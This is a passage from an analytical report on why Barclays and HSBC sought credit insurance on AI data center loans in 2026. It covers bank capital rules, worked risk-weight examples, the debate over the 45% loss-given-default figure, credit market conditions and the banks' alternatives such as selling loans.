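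Few of these disputes become public, partly because policies can require private arbitration. One that reached the English courts involved the Dutch bank ABN Amro, which had financed cocoa for two trading companies that later collapsed. ABN Amro sold the cocoa at a loss and claimed more than £30 million from Royal & Sun Alliance and other insurers. The bank had a marine cargo policy, which normally covers physical loss or damage, but this one included an unusual clause about customers' defaults. The insurers argued that they owed nothing because the cocoa was undamaged. In 2021 the High Court ruled that the clause covered the bank's credit losses, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The case is a poor guide to how insurers treat claims under an ordinary credit policy, since the dispute arose because the credit cover was part of a property policy.

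The record also contains little that resembles a data center loan. Only 10 of the 136 claims in 2025 were for non-trade credit insurance, which covers loans that don't finance the sale of goods. Those 10 claims totaled $58 million, less than a quarter of the $250 million claim in the example. The survey's list of industries includes mining, aircraft leasing and railways, but not data centers or cloud computing.

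## How much capital does the insurance free?

Insuring half of a $10 billion loan portfolio could free anywhere from less than $20 million to more than $500 million of a bank's capital. The amount depends mostly on how much safer the insurers are than the borrowers under the capital rules. A UK rule due on 1 January 2027, about two months after the Barclays and HSBC talks became public, will reduce that amount for many policies.

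### Substituting the insurer for the borrower

A loan's risk weight normally reflects the borrower's credit. The bank may instead apply the insurer's risk weight to the insured part of the loan, a method called substitution. If the borrower's weight is 100% and the insurer's is 50%, insuring half of the loan lowers its average weight to 75%. If the insurer is as risky as the borrower, the insurance frees no capital.

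An insurance policy is unfunded protection, which the UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), treats as a third party's promise to pay. The PRA lets banks count such promises only if they meet certain conditions. The main ones come from the international Basel standards, on which both the UK and EU rules are based:

- The bank has a direct claim on the insurer, and the policy clearly identifies the loan and the amount covered.
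- The policy is legally enforceable in every relevant country.
- The insurer can't cancel or shorten the cover on its own initiative, unless the bank stops paying the premium.
- The insurer can't raise the premium because the borrower's credit has worsened.
- No term outside the bank's control can release the insurer from paying promptly after a default.
- The bank can claim without first suing the borrower.
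- The insurer is an acceptable provider, which usually means that it has a credit rating.

The London market's model policy fits most of these conditions. It excludes fraud and serious breaches, but those are within the bank's control. It also gives the option to pay on the loan's original schedule, and the Basel standards let a guarantor take over the borrower's payments instead of paying a lump sum. An exclusion for nuclear incidents is harder to reconcile with the standards, because no bank can prevent one. A bank that wants capital relief may therefore try to remove that exclusion. It also normally needs a legal opinion that the policy is enforceable.

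The cover should also last as long as the loan. If the policy ends earlier, the bank multiplies the insured amount by (t − 0.25) / (T − 0.25), where t is the number of years left on the policy and T is the number left on the loan, capped at five. If the policy has less than three months left, it doesn't count.

This matters when construction runs late. Suppose the loan and the policy both have a year left, and the lenders give the developer six more months to repay. If the insurers don't extend the policy as well, only 60% (0.75 / 1.25) of the insured amount still counts.

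### The risk weight formula

Banks calculate risk weights in two ways. Under the standardized approach, they look the weight up in the regulator's tables. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, which large banks such as Barclays and HSBC use for much of their lending, they put estimates of the borrower's risk into a formula. For loans to companies, the formula is:

Risk weight = 12.5 × LGD × (D − PD) × A

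Three of its parts have formulas of their own:

D = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

A = [1 + (M − 2.5) × b] / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

The expression for R is a shortened form of the official one and gives the same answer to many decimal places.

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| PD | Probability of default: the estimated chance that the borrower defaults within a year |
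| LGD | Loss given default: the share of the loan that the bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults |
| D | The share of similar borrowers that would default in a year so bad that it should come only once in 1,000 years |
| R | Correlation: how strongly borrowers tend to default together, from 12% for risky companies to 24% for safe ones |
| M | The loan's remaining life in years, usually between one and five |
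| A | An adjustment that raises the weight of longer loans |
| N and G | The normal distribution's cumulative probability function and its inverse |
| 12.5 | 1 divided by 8%, the basic minimum capital ratio |

The formula subtracts PD from D because a bank is supposed to use its income and provisions to cover the losses it expects in an average year, and capital to cover losses beyond that.

The risk weight is proportional to LGD, so halving LGD halves the risk weight. Banks estimate both PD and LGD under the advanced IRB approach, but under the foundation approach they estimate only PD and regulators set LGD. The dispute over credit insurance stems from this difference.

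### A worked example

Under the formula, a 2.5-year loan to a large company with a PD of 0.70% and an LGD of 40%, the foundation value for ordinary companies, has a risk weight of 71.6%. An insurer with a PD of 0.26% and an LGD of 45% has a risk weight of 50.5% over the same period, but only if the formula uses the ordinary correlation.

The rules multiply the correlation by 1.25 for large financial firms, because they tend to get into trouble at the same time. The multiplier covers regulated financial groups, including insurers, with assets of at least $100 billion under Basel or €70 billion under EU rules. It also covers unregulated financial firms of any size. The 50.5% figure therefore applies to a medium-sized specialist insurer, but is too low for a group the size of AXA or Chubb.

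| Step | Smaller insurer | Large insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (R) | 22.5% | 28.2% |
| Default rate in a very bad year (D) | 6.58% | 8.66% |
| Subtract PD of 0.26% | 6.32% | 8.40% |
| Multiply by LGD of 45% | 2.84% | 3.78% |
| Multiply by maturity adjustment of 1.42 | 4.04% | 5.37% |
| **Multiply by 12.5 to get the risk weight** | **50.5%** | **67.2%** |

Suppose a bank insures half of a $10 billion portfolio of such company loans. Without insurance, the portfolio adds $7.16 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets. Cover from the smaller insurer lowers the risk weight on the insured $5 billion by 21.1 percentage points, which cuts risk-weighted assets by about $1.06 billion. Cover from the large insurer lowers the weight by 4.4 points, which cuts them by about $0.2 billion.

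For a bank that holds capital equal to 13% of its risk-weighted assets, those cuts free about $137 million and $29 million of capital. These amounts are 15% and 3% of the about $931 million that the whole portfolio would need without insurance.

Many banks used to assume that they would lose 20% to 30%, or even less, if an insurer failed, rather than 45%, according to *EU lawmakers float credit insurance reform*, an article in the trade finance publication GTR. At an LGD of 25%, the smaller insurer's weight falls to about 28% and the large insurer's to about 37%. The same insurance frees $283 million with the smaller insurer or $223 million with the large one.

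The PD matters at least as much as the LGD. A PD of 0.26% is high for a strong insurer. ITFA uses 0.05% for insurers rated A- or better, which is also the lowest PD the new rules allow for a company. The table compares the two assumptions for the same $5 billion of cover.

| Insurer's PD | LGD | Smaller insurer: weight | Capital freed ($ million) | Large insurer: weight | Capital freed ($ million) |
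|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26% | 45% | 50.5% | 137 | 67.2% | 29 |
| 0.26% | 25% | 28.1% | 283 | 37.3% | 223 |
| 0.05% | 45% | 19.7% | 338 | 26.7% | 292 |
| 0.05% | 25% | 10.9% | 394 | 14.8% | 369 |

Raising the LGD from 25% to 45% reduces the bank's capital relief by 14% to 21% with a very safe insurer and by 52% to 87% with the riskier one. Several insurers usually share a large policy, so a bank's actual result would be a mixture of these rows.

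The table also assumes that borrowers have drawn the full $10 billion. Under the new rules, most undrawn commitments count at 40% of their value. If borrowers had drawn only half, the portfolio would count as $7 billion, and the same policy would free 30% less capital until they drew the rest.

### Why project finance loans give a different answer

The worked example uses a loan to an established company, but much data center debt is owed by project companies. Banks often find it hard to estimate a PD for a new company with one unfinished building. The UK rules therefore offer a method called slotting, in which a bank places each project in one of several supervisory categories, each with a fixed weight. PRA (2026), a set of amendments made in July, refers banks to Article 153(5) of the UK rules for those weights.

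A bank chooses a category based on the project's finances, contracts, legal setting, sponsor and security. The standard risk weights for a performing loan are 70% for "strong", 90% for "good", 115% for "satisfactory" and 250% for "weak". The weights for "strong" and "good" can fall to 50% and 70% if the loan has less than two and a half years left.

The table shows the effect of insuring half of a $10 billion portfolio in each category, again with an insurer PD of 0.26%, an LGD of 45% and a capital ratio of 13%.

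| Category | Weight without insurance | Capital freed, smaller insurer ($ million) | Capital freed, large insurer ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% | 127 | 18 |
| Good | 90% | 257 | 148 |
| Satisfactory | 115% | 419 | 311 |
| Weak | 250% | 1,297 | 1,188 |

Insurance thus frees the most capital on the loans that insurers are least likely to want to cover. The middle rows are probably the most relevant to data center construction. The Basel standards roughly equate "strong" with an investment-grade rating and the next two categories with the upper junk ratings. The *Financial Times*'s sources expected the Hubbard bonds to be rated junk, despite Google's guarantee.

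For loans with more than two and a half years left, insurance frees less capital as maturity increases, because the insurer's weight keeps rising while the slotting weights stay the same. At five years, the large insurer in the table would have a weight of about 100%. Insuring a "good" project would then free no capital, because the project's own weight is only 90%.

Under the standardized approach, unrated project finance loans have a risk weight of 130% before the project is operational, 100% afterwards and 80% if the finished project is high quality. "Operational" means that the project earns enough to meet its remaining obligations and that its long-term debt is falling. Hubbard would therefore stay at 130% throughout construction and probably for some time after the first building opened.

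An insurer rated in the A range has a risk weight of 50% under the standardized approach, which doesn't use LGD. Insuring half of $10 billion in unfinished projects would cut risk-weighted assets by $4 billion and free $520 million of capital. Insuring half of the same amount in completed projects would free $325 million, or $195 million if they were high quality.

These weights also matter to banks that use the IRB approach. The new rules include an output floor, which will eventually stop a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standardized approach would give. If a bank is at the floor, a $4 billion cut in its standardized risk-weighted assets lowers that total by only $2.9 billion (72.5% of $4 billion).

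Some data center loans may not count as project finance. A campus with its own gas plant resembles the power stations for which regulators designed the category, but a plain building that a developer rents out looks more like commercial property. The Basel standards generally give construction loans on commercial property a risk weight of 150%. Insurance would free more capital on such a loan, but only because the bank would have to hold more to begin with.

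The UK is also replacing a capital discount for infrastructure lending with a separate adjustment, so that banks' overall requirements for these loans don't rise. The discount is for facilities that support essential public services, and a data center built for one AI lab may not qualify.

### What changes on 1 January 2027

The final Basel reforms stop banks from using their own LGD estimates for financial firms, including insurers. Banks must use the foundation value of 45% instead. In the EU, this has applied since the start of 2025.

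The UK has adopted the same 45% figure but delayed its start, as GTR reports. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026), the final policy statement on the UK version of the reforms (Basel 3.1), confirms that the rules take effect on 1 January 2027. The PRA postponed them by a year because it was unsure when other major countries would adopt the reforms and wanted to protect UK competitiveness. It made no substantive changes to the credit risk rules it had published in near-final form in 2024, and its July 2026 amendments did not change the treatment of insurers.

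When the talks became public, a UK bank with the necessary permission could therefore still use its own LGD estimate for an insurer, but not for much longer. Banks recalculate their risk-weighted assets under whatever rules are in force at the time. If Barclays had bought cover in November 2026 on a loan with three years left, it would have benefited from the old rules for about two months and been subject to the new ones for the other 34.

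That makes it unlikely that Barclays or HSBC was hurrying to secure the old treatment. The change also matters less for risky projects than for safe companies. For "satisfactory" project loans insured by a large insurer with a PD of 0.26%, raising the LGD from 25% to 45% cuts the relief by about 38%, compared with 87% on the company loan in the worked example.

The latest draft rules in the United States are stricter still and would not let banks use credit insurance to reduce their capital requirements at all, according to ICISA (2026), an update by the International Credit Insurance and Surety Association. Under them, an American bank in the same lending group as Barclays could buy the same policy and get no capital relief.

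### Is 45% too high?

Insurers and banks have campaigned to cut the figure from 45% to 22.5%. ICISA argues that regulators didn't choose 45% with credit insurance in mind. The Basel standards barely mention the product, so regulators apply the figure for an ordinary unsecured loan to a financial firm. ICISA says a bank with a policy is better protected than a bank that has lent money to an insurer, because EU insurance law gives policyholders extra protection if an insurer fails.

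The bank also has two parties to collect from. If a borrower has a PD of 0.70%, an insurer has a PD of 0.26%, and their defaults are independent, the chance that both default in the same year is about 1 in 55,000. The true chance is higher, because a crisis that bankrupts many borrowers can also weaken their insurers. Under substitution, the bank treats the insured amount as a loan to the insurer alone, without counting the borrower's ability to repay.

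ITFA's main evidence comes from the nine banks whose claims insurers had paid in full. These banks still lost an average of 6% because of the delay in payment. Allowing for a downturn, unresolved cases and the possible failure of an insurer raised this loss given default (LGD) to between 6.4% and 7.3%. ITFA used that LGD and the borrowers' own probabilities of default (PDs) to calculate how much capital the loans needed. The actual requirement, based on an insurer with a PD of 0.05% and an LGD of 45%, was more than twice as high.

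That ratio depends heavily on the borrowers. With an LGD of 7%, the formula gives the company in the worked example a weight of about 12.5%, compared with 19.7% for ITFA's insurer, or 26.7% if the insurer is large. For a riskier borrower with a PD of 2%, the weight rises to 17.9%, close to the 19.7% for ITFA's insurer. ITFA's result is therefore a weaker argument for cutting the requirement on speculative data center loans than on loans to solid companies.

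ITFA also used a second set of data, on 34 insurers that defaulted between 2000 and 2020 while owing money to 11 European banks. The banks lost an average of 15%, which ITFA's adjustments raised to between 19% and 22%. This data is closer to what the 45% is supposed to measure, and it explains why the industry settled on 22.5%. ITFA (2025) limits the request to insurers rated at least A- and subject to Solvency II, the EU's capital rules for insurers.

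The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts much of the detail of EU bank rules, rejected the case in an October 2024 report, before ITFA made these adjustments. In its summary of the report (EBA 2024), the EBA accepted that an insured bank can collect from two parties but said the same is true of any guarantee, so insurance is not at a disadvantage. It also found "a lack of satisfactory data evidence" for a different LGD.

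According to ITFA's report, the EBA objected that the claims data covered only resolved cases and made no allowance for a downturn. The data also contained no case in which both the borrower and the insurer had defaulted. Only four of the 34 failed insurers came from the EU, and none of them was a credit insurer. Banks lost just 4% on those four, which helps the industry's case, but four insurers are too small a sample to support a rule.

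ITFA's 2025 report answers some of these objections by adding the missing allowances and modeling what would happen if insurers failed. However, it can't supply the evidence the EBA most lacked, because no EU credit insurer has ever defaulted. The industry sees this as proof that the product is safe, but to a regulator it means that nobody knows how much banks would recover if a large credit insurer failed during a wave of claims. The data suggest that 45% is too high for most insured loans, but they are too limited to show that 22.5% is right.

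The effect on the use of insurance is also uncertain. EU banks' insured exposures fell by more than €4 billion in the first half of 2025, just after the change, according to ICISA's *Response to discussion on the simplification and assessment of the credit risk*, a 2026 submission to the EBA. ICISA blames the 45% figure and says the fall meant €29 billion less lending to the economy. But the surveyed banks had about €400 billion to €500 billion of insurance in total, so the fall was small and could have other causes. Banks buy credit insurance mostly to stay within their lending limits and secondarily for capital relief, according to ICISA's *EBA publishes report long awaited report on the use of credit insurance*.

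### The amendment in the European Parliament

In February 2026, the European Parliament published an amendment by five members from the Brothers of Italy party that would have cut the LGD to 22.5%. GTR reports that it was one of hundreds of amendments to a package on securitization, the bundling of loans into securities for investors. ICISA supported the amendment but admitted that it had no direct connection with securitization and that its prospects were uncertain.

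The amendment appears to have failed. The Parliament's economic committee approved the capital part of the package on 5 May by 33 votes to 25, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve 'Seekatz' report on reform of regulatory framework*. The official summary of the committee's changes, in the European Parliament's *Amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 on prudential requirements for credit institutions*, covers securitization and government debt but does not mention credit insurance. A summary could omit a short clause, but that seems less likely for one that would have halved a capital requirement. The full Parliament approved the package on 21 May and opened negotiations with EU governments, according to Roux (2026) in *EU full assembly approves securitization deal, opening talks with member states*.

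The industry has since put its case to the EBA again, as part of a wider review of the credit risk rules. ICISA expects any resulting change to take effect in mid-2028 at the earliest. The PRA doesn't intend to depart from the Basel standards without clear justification, but it has reserved the right to reconsider if other regulators depart from them. On ICISA's timetable, the 45% would still be in force in January 2028, when the second Hubbard building is due to be finished.

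## Why did the banks look for cover in October 2026?

Barclays wanted to make room for more lending, according to Duarte and Shaw. That is the only reported purpose of its talks with insurers. HSBC said only that its plans were normal portfolio management. Limits on lending to one borrower or industry probably also contributed, but the evidence comes mostly from other banks. Neither bank has said that it needed to save capital or that it feared losses.

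### The credit market that month

By October, companies building AI infrastructure were finding it harder and more expensive to borrow. Worldwide AI-related debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026).

CoreWeave had the most visible trouble. The price of its five-year bond fell 16% between July and October 20, pushing its yield up from 10% to 15%, according to the press report that Econbrowser quotes. CoreWeave owed nearly $50 billion, and its bonds due in 2032 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar, according to Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026).

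An October 28 Bloomberg report, published in Spanish by Gestión as *Wall Street empieza a ahogarse en la ola de deuda de la IA* (2026), described a credit market that could absorb little more debt. Bloomberg interviewed more than 30 bankers, investors and others working on data center deals, and all said raising money had become harder within a few months. At least 18 data center financings in the junk bond and loan markets had double-digit yields. To sell a $5 billion loan for the neocloud Volta, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer a bigger discount and more interest, which took the yield above 11%. Even the highest-rated data center bonds yielded almost 7%, compared with less than 5% at the start of the year.

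Investors were worried about contracts that let a tenant or customer leave. One hedge fund told Bloomberg it had turned down a deal because a party to the contract could withdraw if the project ran more than three months late. A lawyer had seen similar deals in which the customer could leave after a delay of 180 days. Banks lend to unfinished projects on the strength of the lease, and such a clause weakens it. Oracle's force majeure notice on Project Jupiter in September added to these worries.

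The hyperscalers kept raising their spending plans. On October 21, Meta raised the bottom of its range for 2026 capital spending from $130 billion to $135 billion and kept the top at $145 billion, according to 金融界's *AI盛宴突然变成融资考验！Meta领跌科技股，信用市场发出危险信号* (2026). In the third quarter, Meta spent more cash than it brought in, which it had not done in any quarter for more than ten years. Its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier.

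A filing the next day showed that Meta had committed to about $825 billion of future spending, up from about $700 billion in July (张, *Meta未来支出承诺飙至8250亿美元，信用风险指标创历史新高*). The total includes $355.7 billion of leases that were not yet on its balance sheet. Unlike Microsoft, Google and Amazon, Meta generally doesn't rent computing capacity to other companies, so it has fewer ways to recover the cost if it builds too much.

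### What default protection cost

The price of a credit default swap (CDS) is a yearly percentage of the debt it protects. Dividing that price by the share of the debt lenders would lose in a default gives the implied chance of default per year. This overstates the default rate investors expect, because sellers also charge for bearing the risk.

On October 22, Meta's five-year CDS reached a record of about 119 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), according to ICE data that 张 cites. Protecting $10 million of Meta's debt cost about $119,000 a year. If lenders would lose 60% in a default, as traders usually assume, the price implies a 2% chance of default each year, or about 9% over five years.

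The table applies the same calculation to other companies. The prices for Oracle and SpaceX come from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, and those for SoftBank and CoreWeave from Reuters.

| Company | Date of price (October 2026) | CDS price (basis points) | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22 | 119 | 9% |
| SpaceX | 20 | 242 | 18% |
| Oracle | 20 | 343 | 25% |
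| SoftBank | 15 | 424 | 30% |
| CoreWeave | 15 | More than 1,000 | More than 56% |

The press report quoted by Econbrowser put CoreWeave's implied chance of default above 60%, which corresponds to a price of about 1,100 basis points.

The price of insuring Meta's debt reached a record but was still low. Duarte and Shaw link it to fears that Meta would issue more debt, which can lower the value of its existing bonds even if investors are sure that Meta will repay them. The price of insuring Oracle's debt rose from 288 basis points to 343 in less than a week. Oracle's price is more worrying for construction lenders, because the banks had lent tens of billions of dollars to projects that depend on rent from Oracle.

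Demand for hedges may have caused some of these increases. Barclays strategist Jigar Patel found that trading in CDS on the ten largest hyperscalers and chipmakers reached $140 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $17.7 billion a year earlier, 华尔街见闻 reports. When many lenders want protection at once, sellers can charge more even if they have learned nothing new about the borrower.

### Was the market "jammed"?

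Duarte and Shaw report that Pablo Salame, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Citadel, said on October 26 that the credit market was "getting jammed right now because it hasn't figured out a good way" to offload the risks of the borrowing boom.

The head of technology, media and telecoms lending at a large European bank complained to Bloomberg that selling debt or transferring its risk could take five months. That could be true even if every borrower repays. Suppose a bank takes on $1 billion of new loans a month and needs five months to pass each one on. It will always have about $5 billion on its books. If the process slows to eight months, that grows to $8 billion without any change in how much the bank lends.

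Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities, a trading firm separate from Salame's hedge fund, largely shared Salame's concern. Roberts said it might soon be hard to find buyers for more debt that relies on the same few investment-grade companies. But Citadel Securities was not predicting a credit crunch, and big technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars in the same week that Salame spoke.

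CITIC Securities, a Chinese broker, thought investors were too worried about CoreWeave and that neoclouds could still cover their short-term funding gaps, according to an October 19 headline on 华尔街见闻. Mills also points to Anthropic, whose revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter and which began to generate more cash than it spent. That is good news for lenders who depend on Anthropic's rent. But both points are about whether borrowers and tenants can pay. Salame was talking about whether banks can find somebody else to take the risk, and none of the bankers in Bloomberg's report disputed that this had become harder.

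### To make room for more lending

Duarte and Shaw linked Barclays' aim to hyperscalers' soaring funding needs. They did not attribute this link to a named person, but their sources knew about the talks.

The explanation fits market conditions at the time. Meta and its rivals needed far more money than a few months earlier, and lenders could charge them much more for it. A bank with room for new loans in late October could have earned a double-digit yield on some of them. JPMorgan and Citigroup had the same aim a month later, when they sought investors to take on some of the risk of their AI loans, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026).

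On the other hand, some banks were losing interest in new AI loans. Reuters reported on November 9 that banks that had been eager to fund AI deals a few weeks earlier were now reluctant to do more, even with guarantees from the biggest technology companies. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had already confirmed that his bank was tightening credit, according to Mills. Barclays may have changed its mind too, and could use any lending capacity it gained for other kinds of loans.

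This explanation is much weaker for HSBC. Its chief financial officer said data center lending was not a significant part of the bank's growth plans, and Bloomberg did not report that HSBC wanted to do more of it.

Even for Barclays, the wish to lend more only partly explains why it sought cover. A bank that could already lend as much as it liked wouldn't need to pay insurers to make room for more loans, so something must have been holding Barclays back, most likely a lending limit or the cost of capital.

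### To stay within lending limits

Several other banks had reached, or were close to, their limits on lending to data centers. In July, the French bank Crédit Agricole was trying to sell about $19 million of a loan for data centers in Hong Kong because it had hit its limit for the industry, according to the Chinese site 中财网. At a risk weight of 100% and a capital ratio of 13%, the sale would free only about $2.5 million of capital. That is trivial for a bank of its size, so the limit must have been a serious constraint.

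The European banker who described the five-month wait also told Bloomberg that their bank, which Bloomberg did not name, was close to its lending limit for the sector. Barclays had judged that several banks in Asia were also struggling to keep up with the growth of data centers and would screen borrowers more strictly, according to PostToday's *สินเชื่อ Data Center เอเชียชนเพดาน แบงก์จ่อคัดกรองลูกค้าเข้มข้น* (September 1, 2026).

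None of this proves that Barclays was near a limit of its own. Its request is weak evidence that it was, because it wanted cover for more than half of the risk on only some of the loans. A bank with too much exposure to Oracle, for instance, would want heavy cover on the loans that depend on Oracle and might need little on the rest. But it might also ask for this if it thought those loans were riskier.

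A limit on data center lending explains HSBC's October request less well, because the request included projects unrelated to AI. A bank over that limit would only need to insure data center loans, as HSBC had considered earlier. A limit on project finance as a whole, or on lending to a few borrowers, would fit the wider request better.

The credit insurers' association says banks buy this insurance mainly because of limits, so limits are still the most likely constraint at Barclays. This is an inference from how banks generally behave, and Barclays has not disclosed how close it was to any limit.

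### To save capital

In both stories, Bloomberg describes freeing capital as a general benefit of credit insurance but does not say that either bank was short of capital. Both banks had just announced share buybacks. Insuring half of a $10 billion portfolio could also free very little capital, depending on the borrowers and insurers.

Saving capital can still be worthwhile for a bank that has plenty, because it raises the return on each loan if the premium is low enough. Suppose a bank earns 2.5% a year on a $1 billion loan after paying for its own funding. The loan has a risk weight of 100%, the insurer's weight is 50%, and the bank holds capital equal to 13% of risk-weighted assets. The table leaves out tax, running costs and losses.

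| | Yearly income ($ million) | Capital ($ million) | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 25 | 130 | 19.2% |
| Half insured, 1% premium | 20 | 97.5 | 20.5% |
| Half insured, 1.25% premium | 18.75 | 97.5 | 19.2% |
| Half insured, 1.5% premium | 17.5 | 97.5 | 17.9% |

In this example, the policy raises the return only if the premium is below 1.25%, or half of what the bank earns on the loan. A bank that lent early in 2026 was still earning the lower rates of that time in October, when rising CDS prices and bond yields gave insurers good reason to charge more. If capital had been the main motive, the banks would have done better to buy cover in the spring.

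The UK's new capital rules don't explain the timing either. Capital relief was probably a welcome extra for the banks, but there is little evidence that it drove the talks.

### To guard against losses

Banks had reason to worry by October because investors were selling CoreWeave's debt, Oracle might delay its rent at Project Jupiter, and the banks that had lent to that project could not sell their loans at full price. HSBC was interested in hedging data centers specifically, first with one group of buyers and then with another, which suggests that it wanted less of that risk.

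The banks were already looking for protection before October's selloff, but the events of that month made their worry more urgent. HSBC's plan for a significant risk transfer (SRT) became public in mid-September, and Barclays had been talking to insurers for some weeks before Bloomberg reported it. Wall Street banks were looking for ways to protect themselves from a possible AI bubble almost a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Races to Cut Its Risk From AI’s Borrowing Binge* (2025). By then, Morgan Stanley had looked at an SRT, and protection on Oracle's debt cost more than at any time since the global financial crisis.

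It is less likely that Barclays or HSBC expected large losses on the loans they wanted to insure. They would have to tell insurers what they knew about each project, and insurers could check market prices themselves. The banks would also keep a substantial share of any loss. A bank that thought a loan was going bad would do better to sell it, if it could find a buyer. If Barclays really wanted to lend more to the sector, it can't have thought most of these loans would fail.

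A bank can, however, expect a loan to be repaid and still want to limit its losses if it is wrong, especially when many of its loans depend on the same few companies and could go bad together. Tony Trzcinka, a bond manager at Impax Asset Management, told Bloomberg that the market's reaction had confirmed how closely AI borrowers were connected. Both banks' actions are consistent with this caution, although neither has given it as a reason.

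### Why two London-based banks?

Chance and reporting probably explain part of the timing. Esteban Duarte of Bloomberg co-wrote both stories, and a reporter with good sources among credit insurers would hear about the banks that had approached them. Other banks may have held similar talks that nobody leaked.

London is also a natural place to look for this kind of cover because many of the insurers and brokers work there, and UK rules let banks count a suitable policy towards their capital requirements. The draft US rules would not, which gives American banks a reason to prefer other methods. JPMorgan and Citigroup approached investors about risk transfers in November, as Morgan Stanley had considered doing in 2025. British and American banks may therefore have had similar worries but sought different products.

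The banks' roles in AI lending differ. *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026) lists six big US banks among the leading financiers of data centers: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. These six often arrange the deals as well as lend. Morgan Stanley led the Hubbard loan, and JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sold the loan for Volta.

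These reports more often show the European banks holding part of a loan. The Dutch bank ING was selling about $500 million of data center loans in November, including debt for OpenAI's Stargate program, according to International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026). ING's sales and those planned by the French bank Société Générale totaled as much as $800 million, some of it for projects linked to Oracle, the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 reported on November 18. These figures cover only the loans for sale, so the banks' full exposures may be much larger.

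Barclays falls somewhere in between. It is a European bank with a large US investment banking business, and its request to insurers was more than 12 times the combined sales of ING and Société Générale. HSBC looks more like the other European lenders, at least by its own account.

A Bloomberg headline with Duarte and Shaw's story described European banks as wanting a share of AI profits with less of the risk. By late November, the description fitted JPMorgan and Citigroup equally well.

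### What happened after October

On November 5, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, lost $2.5 trillion in value and entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its recent peak. Reuters reported that the selloff and the US midterm elections, which raised the prospect of stricter oversight of data centers, had made banks more reluctant to lend. European Central Bank officials were also considering a review of euro-area banks' lending to the sector, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Considers Review of Banks’ Data Center Lending Risks* (2026).

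Borrowing costs stayed high. In *The AI boom is running out of credit*, Blakeley (2026) still put the yield on the highest-rated data center bonds near 7% on November 19. She argues that the world has enough money for the AI buildout, and that the question is whether large financial institutions will bet so much of it on one outcome. The banks' lending limits support her view, since a bank can reach its limit for data centers and still have plenty to lend to other borrowers.

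CDS prices for Oracle, CoreWeave and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were at record highs at the end of November, according to HWSW's *Egyre drágább a biztosítás az AI-lufi kipukkadása esetére* (2026). HWSW notes that this didn't mean investors expected Oracle or Alphabet to become insolvent. But Google's guarantee makes the Hubbard loan acceptable to many lenders, and a higher price for Alphabet's credit risk makes such guarantees somewhat less valuable. If Barclays and HSBC were still looking for cover at the start of December, they had more reason to want it than in October and would probably have had to pay more for it.

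## What else can a bank do to shed the risk?

Instead of buying insurance, a bank can sell a data center loan, pay investors to take the first losses on a pool of loans, or buy a credit default swap. It can also wait for the borrower to refinance with bonds. In November 2026, ING and Société Générale were trying to sell loans, while BBVA, JPMorgan and Citigroup were looking for investors to share losses.

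### Selling the loan

In a full transfer, the buyer becomes the lender and must fund whatever the borrower has not yet drawn. Loan contracts often give the borrower a say in who the buyer can be. If the borrower objects, the bank may be able to sell a participation, in which it stays the official lender and passes payments on to the buyer. The buyer then depends on both the bank and the borrower for payment.

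The discount normally applies to the whole commitment, including the undrawn part. If a bank sells a $100 million commitment at 90 cents on the dollar when the developer has drawn $40 million, the discount is $10 million. The buyer pays the bank $30 million for the $40 million already lent and takes on the commitment to lend the remaining $60 million.

ING offered about $500 million of data center loans for sale in early November. It put 12 loans up for auction and asked for bids of at least $10 million by November 19, according to International Business Times. The borrowers included the data center operators Vantage, CyrusOne and EdgeConnex. ING also offered a $25 million share of the loan for Project Jupiter, the delayed Oracle project in New Mexico.

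Banks often sell loans but seldom auction a portfolio made up only of data center debt. 中财网 describes ING's auction as one of the first of its kind. It came in the week of the US midterms, when Texas elected a governor who had called for an immediate halt to data center construction.

Société Générale was trying to sell about $300 million of debt on two other Oracle projects, Lighthouse in Wisconsin and Frontier in Texas. The two projects and Jupiter together raised more than $56 billion of construction debt in 2025. 星島日報, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that sellers were quoting more than 90 cents on the dollar for the Wisconsin and Texas loans, while Jupiter's debt was likely to fetch about 85 cents, down from about 90 in September. Its sources described the sales as portfolio management, not an escape from bad loans. The Wisconsin and Texas prices fit that description better than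 Jupiter's does.

No one seems to have reported what ING's bidders paid. EconoTimes reported on November 28, without naming a source, that HSBC had sold a $300 million position in an Oracle-linked Stargate data center for about 85 cents on the dollar, which would mean a loss of about $45 million. The amount matches Société Générale's offer and the price matches Jupiter's, so EconoTimes may have mixed up different banks' sales.

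A sale at a large discount can leave a bank with less spare capital than before. At a risk weight of 100%, a bank that aims to hold capital equal to 13% of risk-weighted assets needs $13 million for a $100 million loan. If it sells the loan at 90 cents on the dollar, it frees that $13 million but loses $10 million, so its spare capital rises by $3 million. At 85 cents, its spare capital falls by $2 million, before tax and any provisions it has already made. A bank that accepts 85 cents is probably trying to get under a lending limit or avoid a bigger loss later.

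### Paying investors to take the first losses

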